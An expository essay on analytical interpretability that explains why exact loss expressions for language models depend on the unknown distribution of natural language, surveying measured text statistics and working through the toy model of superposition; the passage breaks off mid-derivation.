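# Exact loss expressions for language models and the unknown distribution of natural language

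## Why an exact loss expression needs the input distribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimizer (usually some variant of gradient descent) changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A large language model's basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. All this is easy to write down, but the resulting billions of weights encode internal representations that nobody designed or can read directly. Interpretability is the field of trying to work out what these representations are.

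Most interpretability research is empirical. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, its best-known branch, record a trained network's internal activity and look for the features and circuits that produce its behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "empirical reverse engineering" and argues for a complementary theory that starts from a mathematical description of training. Analytical interpretability takes this approach, deriving what a network represents from the loss, the architecture and the data, without first examining a trained model. A successful derivation would explain why a representation arises as well as what form it takes, and it would apply to every network that meets the assumptions. A circuit found by inspection is known to exist only in the network studied until someone checks others.

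The usual starting point is an exact loss expression, a formula that gives the average loss as a function of the weights, with the average over inputs already worked out. One can use it to compute where the minimum lies and, in good cases, the path training takes towards it. Nobody has such a formula for a large language model trained on real text. Simon and colleagues divide a learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule, all of which they say can be inspected. The data are difficult because they come from an unknown distribution. Anyone who has the corpus can read every sample in it, but data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

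### The population loss

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct answer, $f_\theta(x)$ the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss on a single example. The population loss is the average of $\ell$ over everything that could come in:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability of each pair of input and answer; for continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The training code specifies the function $f_\theta$ and the loss $\ell$, but not the probabilities $p(x,y)$, which multiply every term. Without these probabilities, we can still draw samples and estimate $L$ at successive settings of the weights, which is all that training requires. But these estimates don't give us a formula for $L$ that we could solve.

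How much of $p$ one has to know depends on the loss and the architecture. In the easiest case it is surprisingly little.

### Squared loss, with and without a ReLU

Take a linear model, $f(x)=Wx$, with the squared error as its loss. Multiplying out the square gives

$$L(W)=\operatorname{tr}\mathbb{E}[yy^\top]-2\operatorname{tr}\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[xy^\top]\big)+\operatorname{tr}\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,W^\top\big)$$

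The three averages in this formula can be computed from the means and covariances of $x$ and $y$, so two datasets with the same means and covariances give the same loss for every $W$, even if they differ in other ways. Means and covariances are the sufficient statistics of this problem, meaning that the loss depends on the data only through them. The same is true for deep linear networks, which stack several linear layers and come up again in the discussion of word embeddings.

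A ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With a ReLU, the loss of a single unit becomes $\mathbb{E}[(y-\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x))^2]$. The unit is active only on inputs with $w\cdot x>0$, and this set of inputs changes with $w$. An exact expression for the loss therefore requires knowing how the inputs are distributed on the positive side of every direction $w$ that training might reach, which a covariance matrix does not tell us.

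A very small example is enough to show the difference. Let $x$ be a single number, and let the model be a constant $c$ whose task is to predict $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The population loss is

$$L(c)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2]-2c\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)]+c^2$$

and the best $c$ is the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. If $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, the formula becomes $c^2-c+0.5$, and the minimum lies at $c=0.5$. If $x$ follows the standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and the formula becomes $c^2-0.798c+0.5$. The last row of the table adds a sparse input, which is nearly always zero and occasionally large.

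| Distribution of $x$ (mean 0 and variance 1 in every row) | Best $c$ | Loss at the best $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ or $-1$, equal chance | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.399 | 0.341 |
| $+10$ or $-10$ with chance 0.005 each, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 0.498 |

The rows differ in the average absolute value of $x$, which the variance does not determine. From the mean and variance alone, one can conclude only that the best $c$ is above 0 and no higher than 0.5.

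This also explains why theorists so often assume Gaussian inputs. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian completely, and every projection $w\cdot x$ of a Gaussian input is also Gaussian, so averages over a ReLU have closed forms and the problem is almost as easy as the linear one. Simon and colleagues list many studies that make nonlinear networks solvable with this or other assumptions about the data. They judge that each model captures part of nonlinear learning, but that no unified framework has emerged. As the table shows, assuming that the $\pm1$ data were Gaussian would give an optimum a fifth too low, even if the algebra were correct.

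Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, also assume an input distribution so that they can calculate a loss, but on a larger scale. They wanted to describe the activations inside a network without running it on samples, because sampling misses very rare events that may matter. They use a variational autoencoder, a model that represents activations through latent variables with their own probability distributions, and prove that its loss can be calculated without samples. The proof assumes that the inputs are a sum of independent features plus Gaussian noise. Independence lets them build up the distribution of a few projections at a time by adding one feature after another. The proof also requires each layer of the network to add at most one direction of nonlinearity. Larger networks can be decomposed into such layers, but this takes very many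 of them. The description of one layer then serves as the input distribution for the next, so any error in the original assumption about the inputs carries into later layers. They call the applicability "currently fairly narrow".

### Next-token prediction

Language models use neither squared loss nor Gaussian inputs. Their standard training loss is the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write $x$ for the context (all the tokens so far), $y$ for the next token and $q_\theta$ for the model's probabilities. Then

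$$L(\theta)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\big(-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$$

Evaluating an exact loss expression requires the probability of every context and the conditional distribution of what follows it. For a flexible model, a small table of averages is generally not enough, because the model can respond differently to each context. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) expresses the loss for every context length as an average over an "unknown underlying distribution". Counting contexts in text does not recover this distribution, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length and, by Zipf's law, most words are rare.

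The cross-entropy has a useful internal structure. Add and subtract $\log p(y\mid x)$ inside the average, and the loss falls into two parts:

$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{conditional entropy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)}_{\text{excess over the entropy}}$$

The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token given the context. It depends on the language, not on the model's weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the two agree. A perfect model's loss would still equal the entropy, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable.

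Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used this split to interpret loss curves in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size or compute, and took the constant to be the entropy of the data and the shrinking term to be the KL divergence. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with unlimited data would match the distribution exactly. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fits by model size and by compute gave nearly the same constant, 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy, even with results from GPT-3, the largest model they had data on.

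We cannot tell from the loss alone how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's error. Suppose that two next tokens are equally likely after some context, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The expected loss is 0.916 nats, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.223 is error. Now suppose that only one next token is possible and the model gives it a probability of 0.4. The loss is again 0.916 nats, but all of it is error. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) treats the true distribution as that of human writers, so dividing the loss on a given word into these two parts requires asking humans.

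The entropy is a smaller problem for analytical interpretability than the KL term, because it does not depend on the weights and so does not affect which weights minimize the loss. The KL term depends on the weights and contains $p(y\mid x)$ for every context.

### Known is not the same as tractable

There is an obvious reply to all this. The developers of a model have its training corpus, so they could put the frequencies in the corpus in place of the unknown probabilities. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes the training loss in just this way. He groups the corpus by distinct contexts $\bar x_1,\dots,\bar x_m$, takes the share $\hat\pi_j$ of each context and the frequency $\hat p_{j,z}$ with which token $z$ follows it, and obtains

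$$\hat L(\theta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat\pi_j\sum_z\hat p_{j,z}\log q_\theta(z\mid\bar x_j)$$

This expression is exact and requires no assumptions about language. It splits into an entropy and a KL divergence as before, with corpus frequencies in place of probabilities. Most of the $\hat p_{j,z}$ are zero because few tokens follow a given context. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) starts from that pattern of zeros to analyze model representations.

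The formula exists, but it has two problems as an answer. The first is that the corpus is a sample. A context that occurs once has a single recorded continuation with frequency 1, so minimizing $\hat L$ would require assigning zero probability to every other possible continuation. (As Thrampoulidis notes, no finite weights reach this minimum, because a softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never outputs an exact zero.) A model that did assign those zeros would predict new text badly, so its population loss would be very high.

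The other problem would remain even with a perfect corpus. Modern systems train on trillions of tokens. A computer can work through a sum with that many terms batch by batch, as training already does, but nobody can tell from the sum where a word's vector will end up. A derivation needs a distribution that is tractable as well as known, meaning simple enough that the average over inputs reduces to a few quantities that a person can analyse by hand or get from a small calculation.

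In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) isolated this difference by training 151 small transformers to name the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The inputs were uniformly distributed, so the distribution was completely known, and there were $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives its exact average accuracy, which was 0.9992 across the models. This brute-force calculation treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't show how the model finds the largest number.

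They then used their reverse-engineering finding that the models attend more strongly to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A proof that used part of this structure guaranteed an accuracy of 0.953 with about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer. Still shorter proofs guaranteed about 0.70 or less. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding, but they gave looser bounds. Part of the looseness came from small leftover terms without recognisable structure, which had to be bounded by their worst case. They measured accuracy but report that log-loss needs little extra work. For exact loss expressions, I think this means that the value of the average is easy to state but uninformative, and that any insight comes from the shortcut.

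Researchers hope that such shortcuts exist in natural language data. Simon and colleagues observe that in many cases models appear to learn from a small set of sufficient statistics. They list as an open problem which statistics these are and whether they differ between models or stages of training.

### What the distribution leaves undetermined

Even a tractable description of the distribution of all text would not be enough for analytical interpretability, because the distribution fixes which predictions are best but not how a network arrives at them. The architecture limits which functions the network can compute. Where many settings of the weights reach the same loss, the optimizer determines which of them the network ends up with.

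Thrampoulidis works out that choice in a simplified case. He keeps the vectors that represent contexts fixed and trains only the last linear layer, under conditions in which the training loss can approach its lower limit. For tokens that follow a given context in the corpus, gradient descent makes the difference between two tokens' scores equal to the logarithm of their frequency ratio. If "doctor" follows twice as often as "lawyer", their scores end up $\log 2$ apart. In the remaining directions, the weights grow without limit and line up with the solution that separates the tokens that occur from those that never do by the widest margin, a direction that the frequencies alone do not determine.

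In networks with hidden layers, the starting conditions matter too. Simon and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the target's three directions, so its hidden units came to resemble the target's. When they used the same data and task but multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved and the hidden units did not come to resemble the target's.

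In a large family of models that includes autoregressive language models, the last layer turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, each token $y$ has a vector $g(y)$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. If two such models with vectors of the same dimension give identical probabilities everywhere, and the vectors of at least one of them span the whole space, then their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This is called an identifiability result because the output distribution determines the representation up to such a transformation. It is an exact version of the idea that a model close to the best possible loss has little freedom left in its representations.

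Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025) that the conclusion fails when the models' distributions are only nearly identical. For any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close whose representations are far from any linear relation. In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the token vectors lie around a circle, and each input's vector points towards its correct token. A second model is built the same way, but with the tokens in a different order around the circle. Both models favour the same token for every input and disagree only about the ranking of the others. As all the token vectors are lengthened, the favoured token's probability approaches 1 in both models. The disagreement then concerns ever smaller probabilities, so the KL divergence goes to zero,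 while the input vectors stay where they were. In a simulation, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

A construction shows what is possible, but training might never find it. In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues give some evidence about what training does find. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and found two runs with nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but different cluster orders. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so this is better evidence about models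 with similar loss than about models with similar distributions. In a separate synthetic task, wider networks were more alike, which gives some reason to expect less of this variation in large models. The theorems cover only the last layer, and for earlier layers there is not even an exact identifiability result.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), traces the cause to near-zero probabilities. Differences between these probabilities barely change the KL divergence, which is the quantity that cross-entropy training reduces. The root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores before the softmax does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. The KL divergence bounds this difference only if every token has at least some minimum probability $\tau$, and the bound includes a factor of $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$.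 With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000 and the factor is at least 23 million, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. When Nielsen and colleagues trained small models to imitate a larger one, those trained to match its scores kept more of the concepts that a linear classifier could read from the larger model's representations than those trained to match its probabilities in KL divergence.

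## What is known and unknown about the distribution of text

Counting how often each token follows each context in a corpus can give the distribution of text only for very short contexts, because there are too many possible longer ones. Large training corpora hold about $10^{13}$ tokens. Meta trained even Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, on up to 9 trillion, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $1.25\times10^{14}$ possible contexts of three tokens, which is already more than the number of positions in such a corpus. There are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible contexts of ten tokens.

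Most of the $10^{47}$ strings are gibberish, so this comparison overstates the problem. A fairer count includes only typical contexts. If each token carries $h$ nats of uncertainty on average, there are roughly $e^{hn}$ typical sequences of $n$ tokens. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to measure 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit. At that rate there are about $10^{22}$ typical contexts of twenty tokens, still a billion times the number of tokens in the corpus. The true number is probably higher, because the first tokens of a passage are harder to predict with so little context before them.

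Counting characters instead of tokens doesn't help much. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the entropy of model-written text from counts over an alphabet of about 45 characters. With that alphabet, there are about 4 million possible contexts of four characters and 8 billion of six. The estimate stops at six characters, about the length of one word.

### What can stand in for counts

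An older remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability from continuations that occur in the corpus to those that don't. It usually does this by using a shorter context, so if a ten-token context is missing from the corpus, it uses the continuations of the last two or three tokens instead. This removes the zeros from the corpus frequencies, but it assumes that a long context has the same continuation probabilities as its ending, and whether the earlier tokens matter is part of what we want to find out.

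A trained language model gives probabilities for the next token in any context, however rare. Its average loss on real text, also called its code length, is an upper bound on the true conditional entropy. Cagnetta and colleagues train models on increasing amounts of text and treat the losses as increasingly tight bounds. No matching lower bound exists to show how close these are to the entropy.

One can partly check whether a model matches the true distribution of text by comparing the entropy of its predicted probabilities with its code length. The entropy can be calculated without looking at the actual next token, and the two would be equal on average if the model matched the true distribution. Scheibner and colleagues compared them in four models. In Qwen3 8B, the entropy was systematically lower than the code length, so this model is overconfident and cannot match the true distribution.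 In the other three, the two nearly coincided for long contexts, but this doesn't prove a match. A model that ignored the context and always predicted the overall token frequencies would also pass the test, because its entropy and code length would both equal the entropy of those frequencies.

Even a perfect model's distribution would not be tractable, because it would be described by the billions of weights that analytical interpretability is meant to explain. A smaller trained model can still be useful as an artificial source of text, since researchers can calculate every probability in it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text sampled from other transformers, which had one, two or four layers.

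### Zipf's law

Although nobody has the whole distribution, researchers have measured several of its properties. Each conflicts with an assumption that makes averages easy to compute.

Under Zipf's law, the $k$-th most frequent token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, so a plot of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope $-1$. Simon and colleagues describe the law as holding across many natural and artificial languages. Barkeshli and colleagues found the usual Zipf plot for single tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The probabilities of one token following another gave a broken power law, whose exponent changes partway down the ranking.

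The law conflicts with the assumption that all inputs have comparable frequencies. If it held exactly for 50,000 tokens, the most common token would make up 8.8% of all text and the rarest 0.00018%. The rarer half of the vocabulary would account for only 6% of text. A classic solution for deep linear networks, which Simon and colleagues use as an example, assumes whitened inputs, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is the identity matrix. Suppose that $x$ represents the current token by a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. Then $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ has the token frequencies on its diagonal, and under Zipf's law the largest is 50,000 times the smallest. (The bigram and associative-memory models in a later section assume Zipf's law from the start.)

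### Correlations over long distances

If tokens were independent, the probability of a text would be the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Text obviously violates this at short range, so what needs measuring is how far the dependence extends. Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters $c,c'$ occurs $d$ positions apart, and calculated the mutual information

$$I(d)=\sum_{c,c'}Q_d(c,c')\log_2\frac{Q_d(c,c')}{Q(c)\,Q(c')}$$

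where $Q_d$ is the frequency of the pair and $Q$ the frequency of a single character. $I(d)$ is zero if characters at that distance are independent. With 93 different characters, the table of pairs is small enough to fill by counting, so the method does not need a language model.

In C4, a corpus of filtered web pages, strong correlations fade over 5 to 10 characters, but weak ones persist over thousands. At these longer distances, the mutual information falls roughly as $d^{-0.12}$, where $d$ is the distance in characters, so a tenfold increase in distance reduces it by only about a quarter. In Wikipedia, the mutual information is smaller and seems to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

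Power-law decay of mutual information is hard to reconcile with short memory. In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on a fixed number of previous tokens, and correlations normally decay exponentially. If the mutual information fell by a factor of $e$ every ten characters, it would fall about 8,000-fold between a distance of 10 and a distance of 100. A chain whose correlations decay slowly enough could approximate a power law over a limited range, but it would need far more memory than a few words.

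Distant characters can be correlated without depending on each other directly. Suppose that a corpus mixes documents full of digits with documents that contain none, and that the characters within each document are otherwise independent. One digit then makes another digit 5,000 characters later more likely, because the document must be one of those full of digits. The mutual information between characters in such a mixture does not decay with distance. Scheibner and colleagues make the same point about physics, where correlations can extend further than interactions.

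### Conditional entropy and Hilberg's hypothesis

In 1951, Claude Shannon published an experiment in which people guessed the next character of an English text after reading passages of various lengths. The results suggested an entropy of about 1 bit per character. Twenty-six letters and a space, if equally likely, would carry 4.8 bits each, so about 80% of printed English is redundant. Shannon thought the conditional entropy levelled off at contexts of about 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fitted an entropy that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the context length. If that decline continued, the entropy per character would approach zero as the text grew longer.

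Cagnetta and colleagues use a more general form of Hilberg's hypothesis:

$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$$

Here $H_n$ is the conditional entropy given $n$ previous tokens. This version allows a floor $H_\infty$ above zero and exponents other than one half. A later section discusses the measured values.

In a finite-order model, the entropy stops falling once the context is as long as the model's memory. Scheibner and colleagues extended Shannon's curve to about 10,000 characters, using language models in place of people. On C4, the code length was still falling at the end of that range. The decline was much slower than $1/\sqrt N$, which would mean a tenfold drop between 100 and 10,000 characters. About half of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict with near certainty, and the rest from a general shift towards lower uncertainty.

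Recent estimates of the overall entropy of text are close to Shannon's. Zhong and colleagues measured 2.56 nats per token, which is 3.7 bits per token, or about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. Like all estimates from models, this is an upper bound.

The same limitation weakens the case against finite-order models. The true conditional entropy of a finite-order source must level off, but the code length of a model that had learned the source imperfectly could keep falling with longer contexts, as the model picked up statistics it had missed in training. This is a real possibility, because the four models gave quite different values below 100 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of them agreed almost perfectly, which makes an artefact of one model unlikely. But all four are transformers and might share a weakness.

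The decline could come from direct dependence between characters thousands of positions apart. It could also come from a hidden variable common to the whole text, such as its subject, which can be identified more precisely from a longer context. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that in the second case, the uncertainty left after identifying the variable would have to be under half a bit per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline to uncertainty about the text's effective grammar and uses this explanation to derive a formula for the curve. A finite-order model would be wrong under any of these explanations, but building a replacement would require knowing which one to include.

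### Nested composition

Words make up phrases, phrases make up sentences, sentences make up scenes, and scenes make up a story. This structure conflicts with the assumption, used in the variational-autoencoder proof by Christiano and colleagues, that an input is a sum of independent features from a fixed list. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a list of the words present is the same for both. Adding a feature for each combination would make the list grow with the length of the text. The features would also not be independent, since a feature for a sentence implies the features for its words.

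Composition is harder to measure than word frequency because most of its levels have no visible boundaries. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to find these boundaries in Reddit stories. The model divided each story into at most $K$ coherent chunks, divided those chunks in the same way, and stopped at single tokens or chunks that it left whole. They compared these "semantic trees" with a theory of random cutting, in which all $\binom{n+K-1}{K-1}$ ways of dividing $n$ tokens into $K$ possibly empty chunks are equally likely. The theory fitted the chunk sizes best at $K=4$.

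They also calculated the entropy of the random trees, which at $K=4$ is about 2.5 nats per token. Since this is close to the 2.56 nats of the stories, they suggest that the tree structure might be an important or even dominant part of the entropy of text. I doubt the two numbers can be compared in this way. If a text determines its tree, the entropy of the text equals the entropy of the tree plus the uncertainty about the words given the tree. If the tree accounted for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats, someone who knew only where the cuts fall could almost write out the story. Real semantic trees therefore probably have much less entropy than random ones.

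The chunk sizes also contain little information about meaning. When Zhong and colleagues cut the stories at random, the chunk sizes fit the theory better than when the language model made the cuts (a KL divergence of 0.031 against 0.054), even though the language model kept far more linguistic clauses intact. There is good reason to think that text is compositional, but nobody has yet turned this into a statistic that captures the relevant structure. Cagnetta and colleagues note that a hidden hierarchy could also explain the power-law decay of correlations, and the artificial grammars in a later section are built with such a hierarchy.

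### Genre and time

The measured statistics of text vary by genre, whereas everything so far treats text as coming from a single stationary source, whose probabilities stay the same throughout. Scheibner and colleagues found much longer code lengths for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia, and the curve for poems did seem to reach a plateau. They could not tell whether this was a property of poetry or of how much poetry the models had trained on. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the best-fitting $K$ was 2 for AI-generated children's stories, 3 for human-written ones, 4 for Reddit fiction and 6 for modern poetry.

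Text also changes over time. The term "COVID-19" did not exist before 2020 and appeared in news reports worldwide within weeks of its introduction. Llama 3.2 1B has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so the frequencies in its training data cannot reflect later names and events.

The population loss of a language model depends partly on choices about which text to include. C4, for example, was made by automatically filtering a very large collection of web pages. A different filter would have produced a different mixture of genres, with different probabilities and a different optimum.

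### Does a theory of data have to come first?

Some researchers conclude that the field should concentrate on data instead of the learning process. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a LessWrong post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, describes the reasoning that because deep learning works reasonably well with many architectures and training algorithms, its success must be due to some property of real-world data. The post's author has not yet found a satisfying theory of that property. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a more critical LessWrong post, argues that the theory of learning is now quite sophisticated but still has little to offer on frontier models, which suggests that theorists are looking in the wrong place.

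Simon and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the field needs theories of both the structure in data and how a model with adjustable weights learns it. Both sides of the LessWrong exchange appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out a learner that generalizes well on every possible kind of data. The commenter infers that successful generalization must reflect structure in the data. The reviewer answers that it must equally reflect the learner, since a rock does not generalize from any amount of data. *What Makes Data Suitable for Deep Learning?* (Cohen, 2023) describes a result that involves both the data and the learner. Certain neural networks can predict accurately if and only if the data have low quantum entanglement, a measure from physics of dependence between groups of features.

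Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, with each next edge equally likely. This distribution is fully known and contains no power laws. A learner that counts transitions would have an excess loss proportional to $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, but the transformers' excess loss fell roughly as $D^{-0.75}$. Because the data are the same, the difference must come from the learner, so even a complete description of the data would not be enough to predict it.

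The case for giving data priority is stronger than the case for studying it separately from learning algorithms. Theorists have many solvable models of learning but, for text, only the coarse statistics described above. *Want to understand the structure in the data?*, an unfinished page of an online guide to the field, raises the question of whether anyone can observe the structure of data independently of a learning algorithm. Researchers can do this for the mutual information of characters, but all current estimates of conditional entropy at long range come from trained models, so in practice the study of text already depends on the study of learners.

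Simon and colleagues observe that models often seem to learn from a small set of sufficient statistics. If this is correct, a theory of data has much less to provide. In the strict statistical sense, a sufficient statistic carries as much information about an unknown parameter as the full data. For coin flips, the number of flips and the number of heads are sufficient. *Sufficient statistic paradox* (Cook, 2020) describes a theorem by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois that essentially restricts useful statistics of this kind to exponential families, a limited class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. It would be surprising if a small set of statistics were sufficient for text in this sense.

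The looser sense, which requires only that a particular model's learning depend on the statistics, is more promising. Linear models with squared loss satisfy it exactly. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cites related results for deep linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns in the covariance between inputs and outputs first. For language models, researchers have to test each statistic against each thing they want to predict.

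A second experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues works as such a test. They sampled artificial text from the bigram frequencies of FineWeb-Edu. This text preserves how often one token follows another but discards longer-range structure. If those frequencies were sufficient, two-layer transformers would learn from this text just as they learn from real text. The data-scaling exponent was similar, at about 0.5, for both kinds of text and for text sampled from small transformers. But the exponent for the number of parameters changed steadily as the text became simpler. Bigram frequencies might therefore be enough to predict the data-scaling exponent, but they don't predict the parameter exponent.

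Cagnetta and colleagues predict the data-scaling exponent from two statistics of text, the decay of correlations and the decay of conditional entropy. Their derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models (tables of short token sequences), so the two statistics are enough to predict the exponent only if the model meets it. The exponent also describes only how fast the loss falls, and two models with the same exponent could still represent words differently.

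*Quick Paper Review* also questions whether a theory of data would be useful, and suggests toy models of superposition as a more productive alternative. The mathematics of these models is much simpler than that of most deep learning theory, yet at least one frontier laboratory uses techniques that grew out of them. The models' inputs are independent sparse features, so they do not describe text.

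## Assuming independent sparse features: the toy model of superposition

A layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other. Yet single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that the networks represent more features than they have neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks store the extra features along overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. They tested the idea on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They generated the inputs from a simple distribution, so they could calculate the average over inputs, which can't be done for real text.

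### The model and its loss

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The features are independent of each other, and each is zero (inactive) with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues were mainly interested in small $p$, because many real features seem to be rare. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King.

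The autoencoder compresses the input $x$ to $m$ numbers, with $m<n$, and reconstructs it using the same matrix $W$ and a bias $b$:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),\qquad L(W,b)=\mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, which is 1 here unless stated otherwise. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$, and the output for this feature is

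$$x_i'=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big)$$

The sum over $j$ is the interference from other features. It is zero if all directions are at right angles, which is impossible for more than $m$ features. When feature $i$ is inactive, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

To average the loss, one needs the probability of every pattern of active and inactive features. With 20 features there are more than a million patterns, and a general distribution could give each its own probability. Independence reduces all of these to the single number $p$, because a pattern with $k$ active features has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the loss by the number of active features:

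$$L=(1-p)^nL_0+p(1-p)^{n-1}L_1+\dots+p^nL_n$$

$L_k$ is the sum of the average errors over all patterns with $k$ active features. Within a pattern, the active values are independent and uniform, so each $L_k$ is a sum of integrals of simple functions.

For rare features, the first two terms dominate. With 20 features and $p=0.01$, 98.3% of inputs have at most one active feature. If only feature $i$ is active, the output for feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}((W_i\cdot W_j)x_i+b_j)$, which is zero whenever the two directions form an obtuse angle and the bias is not positive. Two features can therefore share a dimension without increasing the loss if they point in opposite directions and are never active together.

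Without the ReLU, negative interference increases the loss as much as positive interference, and a linear autoencoder does best by keeping the $m$ strongest principal components. *The Persian Rug* (2024), an analysis of a similar autoencoder with the same kind of inputs, notes that the linear version's loss falls linearly with the number of hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that with the ReLU, the model stored more features as $p$ fell. When they trained it to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, it stored only two if the features were always active. At $p=0.2$ it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at $p=0.1$ it stored all five in a pentagon.

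### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension, and its losses can be worked out by hand. Suppose first that the features point in opposite directions, with weights 1 and $-1$ and no bias. The hidden number is $x_1-x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the two average squared errors add up to 1/3. Independent features are both active with probability $p^2$, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$.

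Without superposition, the model instead stores one feature perfectly and always outputs the mean of the other, $p/2$. Its loss is the variance of the unstored feature, $p/3-p^2/4$. The two losses are equal at $p=4/7$, or about 0.57, and superposition gives the lower loss for any smaller $p$.

Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of the second feature. If its importance is $I<1$, opposite directions cost $(1+I)p^2/6$ and leaving it out costs $I(p/3-p^2/4)$. The boundary between them lies at

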